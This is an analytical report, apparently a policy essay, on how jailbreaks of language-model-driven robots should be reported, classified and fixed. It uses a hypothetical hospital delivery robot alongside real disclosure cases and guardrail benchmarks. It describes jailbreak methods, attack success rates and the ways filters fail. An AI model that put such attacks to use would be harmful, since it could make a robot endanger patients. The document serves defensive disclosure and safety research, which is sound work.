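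Under section 524B, a company would struggle to win approval for a new insulin pump that it could not update. But the section applies when a manufacturer seeks authorization, so it does little for equipment already in hospitals. Phil Englert of Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing body, advises hospitals to consider security when planning replacements for these older devices (HealthTech, 2026).

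### Judging by harm instead of scores

CVSS scores were a poor guide to what the FDA and the manufacturers did:

| Flaws | Highest CVSS base score | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospira pumps, June 2015 | 10.0 (version 2) | Close unused network ports |
| Symbiq remote control, July 2015 | 7.1 (version 2) | Stop using the pump |
| St. Jude pacemakers, 2017 | 7.5 (version 3) | Update the firmware, if doctor and patient agree |
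| Contec monitors, 2025 | 9.8 (version 3.1) | Disconnect the monitor |

Scores from different versions are not strictly comparable, but the first two rows use the same version and concern overlapping products. In those rows, the flaw with the lower score received the stronger remedy. The FDA based its advice on what could happen to a patient and what the patient would lose without the device. An integrator could do the same for the delivery robot.

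It should not wait for an injury before doing so. The FDA's list of cybersecurity alerts now covers 13 years, and the agency says it knows of no patient injuries or deaths from the incidents on it, and of no device in clinical use that anyone deliberately targeted. Updates and defences, meanwhile, have caused documented malfunctions. This record gives some reason to doubt that the danger justified a decade of the agency's work, but attacks are harder to detect than failed updates. A doctor notices when a pacemaker fails during an update. If an attacker changes a pump's dose, the hospital may record a faulty pump, and the Contec monitor kept no record of which files it had overwritten. The list also doesn't capture all the harm that attacks on hospitals can do. Englert says that ransomware attacks, which lock up a hospital's systems for money, have already affected patient safety by making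 devices and their data unavailable.

The pacemaker figures suggest that any proposed remedy should also be tested by counting the people it affects when nobody is attacking. Suppose 100 delivery robots each make 40 trips a day. A new version of the model cuts the jailbreak's success rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, but it sometimes brakes late in ordinary traffic, which adds one collision per 100,000 trips. The fleet makes 1.46 million trips a year, so the update causes about 15 extra collisions. If each successful jailbreak causes one collision, the update prevents more collisions than it causes only when attackers make at least 77 attempts a year (14.6 ÷ 0.19).

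The manufacturer could easily miss this problem. By the rule of three, it would need about 300,000 trips without a collision to show that the collision rate was below 1 in 100,000, and the whole fleet would take 75 days to complete them. A speed limiter is much easier to check, because it changes one known quantity and does not change the model. The limiter also carries some risk, since a slower robot delivers medicines later.

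### What robots lack

The FDA can order a recall when a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. It did not need to in these four cases, because manufacturers acted voluntarily or the agency's advice to users was enough. A company that knows a regulator can force a recall has a strong reason to arrange its own. Car makers face a similar regulator, but nobody in the United States reviews the security of a hospital delivery robot before it goes on sale, and no agency has rules as detailed as the FDA's for handling flaws in one. If the integrator decides that speed limiters are too expensive, the hospital can complain, refuse to buy again or stop using the robots.

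Finding the affected machines is also harder. Most medical devices sold in the United States carry a unique device identifier, a code for the company and model that hospitals can check against a warning. Even so, the FDA's notice on the Contec monitors gives an identifier for the CMS8000 but none for the Epsimed MN-120, which is the same monitor under another name. It also mentions that some monitors on sale have wireless connections the FDA never authorized.

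A register of robots would need more than a code on the casing, because two identical delivery robots can run different language models, and a developer that hosts the model can replace it without anyone touching the robot. To find out which machines a jailbreak might affect, an integrator would have to keep a current record of each robot's language model version, controller software and any speed limit. Most of that information is already in the integrator's files, but no rule requires the company to give it to a hospital or to the researcher who found the flaw.

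Official warnings also need readers who can act on them. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that groups representing health care providers and patients had trouble understanding federal warnings about device vulnerabilities and knowing whom in the government to contact. They had this trouble even though there is an agency for medical devices and it has a formal agreement with CISA. The hospital porter who supervises delivery robots has no equivalent agency or agreement to rely on.

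## Who receives a report about a robot jailbreak

When Cynerio found the flaws in the TUG hospital robots, it had only Aethon to deal with, because Aethon made both the robots and their server software. The researcher in the delivery robot case could report to any of four organizations: the company that developed the model, the company that built the wheeled base, the integrator that combined the two into a product, and the hospital that runs it. Each can reasonably argue that another is responsible for the flaw.

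### Four organizations and one flaw

The model's developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose model and has never seen the hospital's corridors. A command to drive forward is harmless in an empty corridor. The developer may also advise customers to put separate controls on movement, as Google DeepMind does. The maker of the base can reply that its product worked correctly because the motors carried out a valid command. Some makers of industrial controllers argued something similar during OT:ICEFALL.

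The integrator bought a model that its developer had trained to refuse harmful instructions, and may be unable to retrain it. The hospital bought a finished product and cannot inspect its inner workings, but the other three may answer that the attacker used a login the hospital issued.

All of this is partly true, so a report could pass through four inboxes without anyone accepting it. The researcher will probably get further by asking each organization what it can change:

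| Organization | What it can change | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and any filter on its servers | Which machines its customers have connected |
| Maker of the base | Limits on speed and force in the controller | What kind of software will send the commands |
| Integrator | Checks between the model and the motors | Whether the wording works on other products with the same model |
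| Hospital | Logins, routes, and whether the robot runs at all | The model's version and the robot's braking distance |

The integrator is the best first recipient of a report because it chose both the model and the base, and it knows which hospitals bought the robot. But it can't warn the customers of other integrators that use the same model, so the model's developer needs the report too. An outsider may struggle to identify that developer. The University of Pennsylvania researchers who jailbroke a Unitree Go2 had to infer which model it ran.

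Some robot makers have openly left security to their customers. *Robot vulnerabilities, contributing publicly, getting acknowledged and raising the awareness*, a forum post, quotes remarks by unnamed manufacturers at ROSCon 2018, a conference for robot developers. One manufacturer knew of reported vulnerabilities in its robots and said "we leave solving those up to the end user". Another said it needed no bug bounties because it had no flaws. The remarks are second-hand and eight years old, and the people who collected them were promoting their own disclosure programme.

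### What model developers will accept

Few developers of leading models have a channel that would accept a report of a robot jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found only two with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both pay bounties for jailbreaks that help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a jailbreak that makes a robot drive at a patient is out of scope. A researcher must also be admitted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement before submitting anything.

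After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened another reporting channel, this one for jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking skills. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an NDA. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other developers, and may publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Similar terms would work well for the delivery robot jailbreak if Anthropic or anyone else offered them for jailbreaks that cause physical harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why hacking got an open channel and weapons did not.

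Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google's exclusion matters most here because the company also develops models for robots. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's bounty programme defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three, and sends content violations elsewhere. A collision isn't a content violation in any ordinary sense, so a robot jailbreak might fit an accepted category, but a researcher would have to submit one to find out.

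"Elsewhere" means a thumbs-down button in Google's chat product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it and found no acknowledgement and no way to track their report. Users can choose the label "Took a harmful action", which fits the delivery robot well, but the robot itself has no thumbs-down button.

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. The argument has some merit, since a bounty pays for a fault that an engineer can fix, while a jailbreak may return in different words. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about repairs, it would still need a way to receive reports, because a developer can warn integrators the same week it receives one, long before it has improved the model.

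SpaceXAI's bounty programme directs reports about models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Overwork could explain the lack of a further response, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest a legal motive, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. If so, the incentive to stay silent could be stronger for robots, because a patient whose hip is broken by a robot is an identifiable person who can sue.

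The NDAs in the OpenAI and Anthropic bounty programmes cover a researcher's findings indefinitely, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already resolved. It is unclear whether a researcher who signs one may tell another developer whose model has the same weakness. With a chatbot, these terms mainly keep findings from rival companies and the public, but if a robot's developer used them, a researcher might be unable to warn a hospital that uses the robot.

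Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs cover prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak. For robots, they would need to be able to tell integrators and operators too.

Researchers also take a legal risk by testing. Trying to get harmful output usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and promises not to sue researchers may not cover jailbreaks. The robot's owner may also object to physical tests. Open Robotics' *REP 2006*, the disclosure policy for the robot software ROS 2, promises no legal action against people who research flaws in good faith. But it prohibits tests on operating robots without the owner's or operator's consent, because someone could get hurt. That condition is reasonable, since a hundred trials with a 150 kg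 robot call for a dummy, an empty corridor and a hospital that has agreed to them. The promise covers only ROS 2's own common packages, so it would not protect someone testing the integrator's software or the model.

### A coordinator's experience with jailbreaks

A researcher who can't get an answer from a developer can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which accepts reports about any company's product and has already handled jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) covers two jailbreaks, reported by different people, that worked with nearly the same wording on competing services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

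CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but Microsoft is not on the list of notified companies.

Only DeepSeek's entry contains a statement. The company thanked the reporter and promised to keep improving its protections, but classed the finding as "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The entry marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the jailbreaks, while the main text lists it among the affected services. Both descriptions can be true if "affected" means something different in each place. DeepSeek didn't deny that the jailbreak worked, only that a working jailbreak was the kind of flaw CERT/CC normally handles.

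The entries for the other six companies read "Unknown", but CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to stop the jailbreaks. The six companies may have answered in some other way, but a reader cannot tell which services changed, so an operator would have learned very little about whether a particular model was still vulnerable.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but added that a weakness shared by so many services increased the risk. The rating was about text, such as phishing emails or instructions for making drugs, and not about a model steering a machine. The notified companies include no integrators. CERT/CC could hardly have found all the integrators, since nobody keeps a public register of which robots run which models. But a hospital technician who knew which model the delivery robot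 ran and found this note would see "low severity" and could reasonably stop reading.

The case does show that a coordinator can take one report to several rival developers and publish under one number. For the delivery robot, CERT/CC would also need to ask each developer to pass the warning to customers who connect its model to machinery. Developers have those customers' contact details, even if they don't know exactly what each customer has built.

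### One form for many recipients

In 2025 Longpre and other researchers argued that outsiders who find flaws in AI systems need a standard report form, legal protection and a way to reach every affected company. FLARE-AI, which many of them helped to build, is meant to provide the form and send reports to the affected companies. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by developers, security coordinators and AI incident databases.

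The 12 reporting systems differed in almost every respect. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. OpenAI's bounty form on the platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, four of them required, while MITRE's form for reporting attacks on AI had 53. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, although recipients said this information was critical for deciding what to handle first.

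Short forms also left out facts that engineers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's name and version, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's location, because laws differ. Most forms collected only the model's name. A robot report also needs details such as the controller's software version, any speed limit in force, the number of trials, and whether the tester restarted the robot between trials.

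FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It directs anyone who answers yes to the third question to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The answers to the first two determine which questions follow. For the delivery robot, the researcher would answer yes only to the second.

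FLARE-AI requires reporters to fill in only six fields, though they can fill in up to 30. It then produces a report that both people and software can read. The reporter can download the report without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. When a report names a particular model, the software automatically adds the relevant recipients. This would help robot researchers, because one flaw may concern several companies that don't talk to one another.

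However, the automatic list consists of developers, security teams, coordinators and incident databases, so the researcher would still have to find the integrator and the hospital. Integrators have to deal with flaws that spread from one company's model into another company's product, which Longpre and colleagues name as a subject for future work. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. These included Google and Nvidia, which develop models for robots, but no company whose main business is building robots.

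Security researchers used early prototypes of the FLARE-AI form to report real flaws they had found before. They pointed out unclear terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, which the developers then corrected. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster responses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed its release in July 2026, particularly its link to CERT/CC, but noted that it depends on AI companies choosing to engage.

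They would like an independent clearing house to go further by grading reports, notifying every affected developer at once and paying researchers from a common fund. This would help with their complaint that developers dispute how severe a finding is and decide alone when to update safeguards. To grade reports about robots, a clearing house would also need engineers who can test the machines.

Developers can also pass reports to one another. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. If one member learned of the delivery robot's jailbreak, other members whose models share the weakness might hear about it through the agreement. An integrator outside the Forum would not hear about it unless its supplier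 passed on the warning.

### Whether a jailbreak can have a CVE

If the flaw had a CVE number, the hospital could match a warning to its own robot, and CISA could add the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's rules are unclear on whether a jailbreak qualifies for a number.

The delivery robot's jailbreak fairly clearly harms integrity, because an attacker replaces behaviour the robot's makers allowed with behaviour they prohibited. The exclusion for getting past "inherently imperfect detection" is a harder obstacle, though it has an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective.

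A developer would say that refusal training is an imperfect form of detection. The model learns to recognize harmful requests but will always miss some, just as a spam filter misses some spam, and nobody issues a CVE for each spam email that gets through. This model stopped the attack in 80 of 100 trials, so it would be an exaggeration to call the technique fundamentally ineffective.

The researcher could answer that when a spam filter fails, the recipient can still delete the message, but when the delivery robot's model fails, there may be nothing else to prevent a collision. The model in effect controls who can order a dangerous movement, and a lock that opened for one wrong key in five would be considered broken. This argument is convincing if the robot has no independent protection, but much less so if a separate controller limits its speed near people. The same jailbreak of the same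 model might therefore deserve a CVE on one product and not on another.

Describing the flaw as a missing safeguard in the robot may avoid part of the dispute. The record would describe a robot that drives at people on its model's command, with no independent check. An engineer could reproduce this every time, without a jailbreak, by sending the movement command straight to the controller. The integrator could list the affected versions and fix them. But the record would leave out the model, so other integrators using that model would not learn that its refusals had failed. They would need a separate notice about the model, perhaps under a CERT/CC number such as VU#667211, which has no CVE.

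A vendor that is a CNA for its own products would have a conflict of interest in judging the report. The researcher may be able to report instead to VicOne, a security company that is a CNA for physical AI. VicOne LAB R7's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers AI systems that directly control physical behaviour, including their "perception, decision-making, and actuation logic". The delivery robot seems to fit that description.

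The policy does not mention jailbreaks, however, so VicOne would still have to decide how the exclusion for imperfect detection applies. The policy also excludes cloud services unrelated to robotics. If a robot's model runs on the model developer's servers and also answers questions for office workers, VicOne could accept a report about the robot and reject one about the model. The policy excludes products that their makers have marked as end-of-life too, which could rule out a hospital's oldest robots.

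VicOne reproduces a flaw before assigning it a number. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the delivery robot's jailbreak work at least once, it would need the robot and about 14 attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.96, if the attempts are independent). The simplest solution would be for VicOne to watch the researcher repeat the trials at the hospital, by video if necessary.

### How robot makers have responded

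The University of Pennsylvania team that developed RoboPAIR, an automated attack on three robots, told the robots' manufacturers and leading AI companies about its findings before publishing them in 2024. Telling both groups meant the team didn't have to decide which was responsible for the flaw. Most of the detailed public records of robot disclosures concern ordinary bugs, such as missing logins. These bugs don't raise the doubts that jailbreaks do about whether they count as security flaws, yet manufacturers have still handled them very unevenly.

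Two well-documented cases, less than a year apart, involve Unitree, a Chinese company that makes robot dogs and humanoids. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of four Unitree models. The flaw gave an attacker complete control of a robot, and the researchers warned that one compromised robot could take over others within range.

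*CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from AHA!, a group of hackers that assigned one of the CVE numbers, gives the dates of the disclosure. The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, by email and through a public page for reporting software problems. On 20 July the company indicated that a fix might take years. The researchers published on 20 September, 129 days after first contact, and within a week AHA! and MITRE had issued four CVE numbers between them. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that Unitree's recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

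CVE numbers therefore don't depend on a manufacturer having a fix. But AHA! complained that one of MITRE's records blended two faults that engineers could fix separately, and issued its own number for one of them. Separate faults are much harder to count in a model. If two wordings make the delivery robot drive at people, they may exploit one weakness or two, and the developer may not know which until it has retrained the model against one wording and tested the other.

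The next case went better. On 27 August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack that again led from Bluetooth to full control, this time of the G1 EDU humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that in July Unitree had already changed its cloud service, which had been giving out robots' secret keys without checking that the person asking owned the robot. According to Laflamme, the new check blocked the attack as demonstrated. However, no version of the robot's own software had been confirmed to contain a fix.

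Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that, according to Laflamme, Unitree released new firmware on 1 September, five days after publication. The firmware reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not tested it. He praised the company's security team for its speed and received $6,700 in bug bounties for the work.

Unitree may have improved after the publicity over UniPwn, which reached the US Congress within days. The flaws also needed different fixes. Unitree could protect every robot at once by adding an ownership check on its own servers, whereas new firmware has to reach each machine. A developer that hosts a robot's model has the same advantage and can put a filter in front of the model overnight, provided that someone has told the developer that the model is driving a robot.

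Bounties matter more for robots than for chatbots because researchers may have to buy the machine. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how Laflamme and another researcher found two earlier flaws in Unitree's Go2. They shared the cost of the robot, bought a $400 controller for it and spent seven days on the work. An independent researcher might manage that for a consumer robot dog, but probably not for a hospital delivery robot. Most reports about hospital robots will therefore probably come from a hospital's staff or contractors, or from companies such as Cynerio that hospitals hire.

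Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces use. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory of 27 July 2026 from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes three flaws in it. One lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network steer it and operate its emergency stop without logging in. Another lets an attacker on the local network cut off the legitimate operator's control and stop them from regaining it. The advisory states that "No solution has been reported at this time", and Modern Robotics & A.I. repeated this in December.

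INCIBE scored the flaws 8.7, 7.7 and 8.7 under CVSS 4.0, with every rating for damage beyond the robot set to None. It had no reported fix to pass on and listed no interim steps for operators. It could at least have advised army units to keep strangers off the robot's network, which required no help from Ghost Robotics. A coordinator announcing a robot jailbreak should likewise include any precautions it can recommend without the vendor's help.

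Other makers refuse to hear reports. IOActive (2026) reports that the researchers who found the flaws in the lawnmower, exoskeleton and window-cleaning robot contacted all three manufacturers. Hypershell, the exoskeleton maker, answered that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports" and did not want research from outsiders either. IOActive itself reported vulnerabilities to six robot makers in 2017, and four replied. Two of the companies promised fixes but never delivered them, and one vulnerability was patched more than a year later. IOActive sees the same pattern in 2026. Both samples are small, and IOActive sells security testing, but Hypershell's refusal was explicit.

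A researcher who received such an answer about the delivery robot would have to go to a coordinator or to the hospital. The hospital is easy to find because the researcher has a login there. Other hospitals with the same robot would depend on the integrator to warn them, and the integrator may be the company that dismissed the report.

### Databases of robot flaws

Robot researchers have long disagreed about whether to record robot flaws in a separate database. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) argued in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* that existing databases gave too little information about robots, and launched a new one. In an Open Robotics forum discussion also titled *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a sceptic replied that the official databases lacked robot flaws because nobody had submitted them. He had helped obtain three CVE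 numbers for ROS packages that year and saw no reason to give up tools and procedures that people already used.

The CVE system seems to be enough for ordinary bugs in robots. The flaws in Unitree's robots and the Vision 60 all have CVE numbers, and a hospital can search for them with the same software it uses for its computers. A separate database makes more sense for jailbreaks, which may never get a CVE number. It could also record details that the CVE system has no place for, such as the number of trials and the robot's speed.

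On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The group's first analysis used data up to 16 November. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., it found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of 255 robot records, or 49.8 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. Attackers could exploit 167 of the robot flaws over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, and stressed that this was its own assessment and not a count of attacks.

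VicOne helped build the database, and the researchers behind its LAB R7 also organize the Robotic Hacking Village, where people practise attacking robots. The company has a commercial interest in showing that robots are insecure. The figures may still be right, but other researchers should check how the group decided that a flaw had a fix.

The comparison with AI software may also exaggerate the gap in actual repairs. "Confirmed evidence" requires someone to announce a fix in a way outsiders can verify, and software companies may be more used to doing this than robot makers. A robot can have a fix that nobody outside the company has confirmed, as with the UniBLEed firmware. But owners have to install most firmware themselves, so a fix they have never heard of won't protect many robots.

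These figures mostly describe ordinary bugs, so they can't show how often makers fix jailbreaks. The 90 per cent for AI software refers to flaws in the programs that run or support AI models, where a patch can remove a coding mistake. It doesn't mean that developers have stopped 90 per cent of known jailbreaks. If the delivery robot's jailbreak did enter such a database, the person filing it could list it under robots or AI software, depending on whether they blamed the integrator or the model's developer.

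## What counts as a fix, and when to publish

A database can list a missing login as fixed once the robot asks for a password. But a company could call the delivery robot's jailbreak fixed after any of five changes, and some would protect a patient in the corridor much better than others. The times below are rough estimates for that robot.

| Remedy | What it stops | Time to reach robots in use | Useful behaviour lost | How to verify it |
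|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported wording | That wording and close copies | Hours, if the developer hosts the model | Almost none | Send the wording again |
| Retrain a filter | Most similar requests | Days or weeks | Harmless requests that look similar | Many trials, with new wordings and harmless requests |
| Retrain the model | Perhaps a whole family of wordings, most of the time | Weeks, or longer if the model runs on the robot | Hard to predict | Repeat the jailbreak tests and the driving tests |
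| Remove a command | Anything that needs that command | One software update | Every legitimate use of the command | Send the command directly and check that the robot rejects it |
| Limit speed, force or area outside the model | Harm beyond the limit, whatever the cause | The same day if the controller has a setting, otherwise a technician's visit | Faster trips and some routes | Measure it |

### Blocking a wording

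A developer should block the reported wording on the first day, since anyone who has seen the report could reuse it. But the block covers very little, because an attacker can paraphrase the sentence. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a similar limit for programs in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*: any finite blacklist of dangerous programs misses some, because every program has infinitely many others that behave identically. An engineer who sends the reported sentence again and sees it fail has confirmed that the block works, but still doesn't know whether the robot resists other wordings.

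### A filter that blocks 99 per cent

The best-documented recent repair of a jailbreak lowered the jailbreak's success rate, but not to zero. In the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 dispute, Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique. The classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 then passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The repair took at most 18 days from the government's order, and it reached every user at once because Anthropic hosts the model.

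The figure covers one technique, and the post does not give the number of attempts behind it. Anthropic adds that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which is reassuring but does not show how often attempts succeed. If 1 per cent of attempts still succeeded and the attempts were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic also analyses past use for signs of misuse, which might catch someone that persistent.

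This can still fairly be called a fix because, according to Anthropic, the model may give information in the remaining cases that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. A robot's remaining failures may not be milder. If a new filter cut the delivery robot's attack success rate to 1 per cent, each successful attack could still cause a collision at full speed.

The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5's filters were already broad before the retraining. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100 per cent.

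Filters for robots also trade usefulness for safety, sometimes to an extreme degree. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six filters in a household simulator, using 300 harmful instructions, five jailbreak methods and 300 harmless tasks. With GPT-4o planning and no filter, 48 per cent of the jailbroken instructions ended in the intended harm. The most protective filter, RoboSafe, which checks each action just before the robot performs it, cut this to 6 per cent. But it also stopped 91 per cent of the harmless instructions, and the share of harmless tasks the robot completed fell from 65 to 11 per cent. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, barely affected normal work, but 36 per cent of the attacks still caused harm.

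Two of the filters missed more attacks when given the robot's camera image along with the text. This is a problem because whether a movement is dangerous depends on what is in front of the robot.

A filter's published results may not hold on another robot. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* found that, in simulation, the RoboGuard filter cut one attack's success rate from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent. Even attackers who could see the filter's internal state succeeded only 5.2 per cent of the time, and the robot still completed all ten kinds of harmless task. When Wang and colleagues tested RoboGuard, 24 per cent of attacks caused harm. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a third test, on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, in which RoboGuard cut one attack's success rate from 81 to 31 per cent but left another's at 94 per cent.

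The three tests used different tasks and measures, so their results do not contradict each other. RoboGuard needs an accurate model of the robot's surroundings, and *RoboJailBench* (2026) found that the system sometimes failed to turn instructions into faithful plans. An integrator that installs RoboGuard should therefore measure the rate on its own robot before quoting one.

Strong protection doesn't always make a robot less useful. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes a system that reviews the task, each proposed action, and each opening of the gripper or pouring movement. On 92 simulated tasks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the planner, it cut the harm rate from 11.23 per cent to zero, and the robot safely completed more tasks. The percentages fit three runs of each task, or 276 runs, so the true harm rate with the system could still be about 1 per cent, or higher if runs of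 the same task tend to end alike. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, the rate fell from 61 to 13 per cent, so an integrator that changes the planner can't assume that the old result still holds.

### Retraining the model

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse. This may stop wordings that nobody has reported yet, but testing only plain requests can make it look more effective than it is. In the simulated RoboGuard experiments, the unprotected planner rejected almost 99 per cent of harmful requests made in plain language, yet the best attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time. A retrained model that refuses every plain request may therefore be no harder to jailbreak.

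New training can also affect how the robot drives, so the integrator has to repeat the ordinary safety tests, as the pacemaker updates suggest. Careful integrators may keep the old model in service until those tests are finished. If the model runs on the robot itself, each robot also needs the new files, and an old one may lack the computing power to run them.

### Taking a command away

An integrator can restrict what the model is able to order instead of improving its judgement. *ROSClaw* (2026) describes software that connects language models to robots running ROS 2. The software checks every command against a list of permitted ones, applies a speed limit to direct movement commands, and blocks and logs anything else. The list is necessary because the speed limit covers only one control channel. In tests cited by *When the World Is the Test Suite*, some models proposed forbidden actions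 up to 4.8 times as often as others, but the software checks every proposal before execution, whichever model makes it. A hospital could also search the log for signs of attempted jailbreaks.

The delivery robot has to drive, so the integrator can't remove movement. But the integrator could remove the command that sets a speed and direction, and allow the model only to name a station, such as the pharmacy. Conventional navigation software would choose the route. A jailbroken model could then send the robot to the wrong ward but could not steer it at a person. However, a nurse could no longer ask the robot to come a little closer or move out of the way.

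Franco and Gershenson show that an allowlist stops being a safeguard if even one entry is an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever program it receives. If the delivery robot's allowlist included a command to run scripts, the model could put the forbidden movement in a script.

### Limits outside the model

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, can contain a coding agent but not a physical action. Many physical actions are also irreversible, so checks have to come before the action. Thea, the system the paper presents, uses fixed checks that the model "can neither skip nor persuade". The paper lists force limits and safety around people among the open problems.

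The robot's own controller and hardware are the last place for such a check. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which describes an operating system for robots, calls their built-in limits on speed, torque and working area the "innermost and most authoritative layer" of safety. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that emergency stops keep working when the model or network fails, and that tests routinely include people entering the robot's workspace. Liu and colleagues note that a final check can stop a dangerous action after every earlier defence has failed, though an overcautious one causes frequent false stops.

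Limiting the delivery robot to 0.5 metres per second would lengthen a 300-metre trip from 3 minutes 20 seconds to 10 minutes. If the limit applied only on the 60 metres that cross a ward, the trip would take 4 minutes 40 seconds, but the controller would have to locate the robot using a map that the model can't edit. An inspector can check the limit with a tape measure and a stopwatch, and the result holds however the jailbreak prompt is worded.

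If an integrator fitted a speed limiter to a robot, the jailbreak would work as often as before, so a record of only the success rate would show no improvement. The same record would show a large improvement if a retrained filter blocked most attempts, even if the rest could still make the robot hit someone at full speed. The record should include both the success rate and the worst remaining outcome.

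### What Vassilev's proof establishes

According to a June 2026 NIST announcement, a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, shows that any finite set of guardrails will fail against some adversarial prompt. The theorem itself is narrower, but if the announcement is right, no amount of filtering or retraining can make a model immune.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He considers a policy that forbids certain prompts, and a checker, which is a program that accepts a true statement when it receives a valid proof of it. The statement he uses is "every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt and *n* is a number of bits. The argument has three steps:

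1. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to one produces another. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a pair, and then outputs that prompt.
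3. This program needs about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed number for the rest. When *n* is large, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs the prompt. This contradicts the statement that the checker has just confirmed.

So for large *n*, the checker can never confirm these statements, although infinitely many of them are true. A second theorem extends the argument to prompts of limited length.

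Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the theorem alone. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs that produce a prompt, not about whether the prompt is forbidden, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about it. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would let no jailbreak through. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, such as that the filter must let all harmless requests pass. With that premise, the conclusion is very plausible and matches experience, but the printed proof does not derive it. Vassilev also notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a jailbreak. The proof also sets no limit on how long finding one could take.

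His practical advice doesn't depend on the gap. NIST summarizes it as constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. For a robot, limiting the damage means using the last two remedies in the table.

### A robot with few allowed actions

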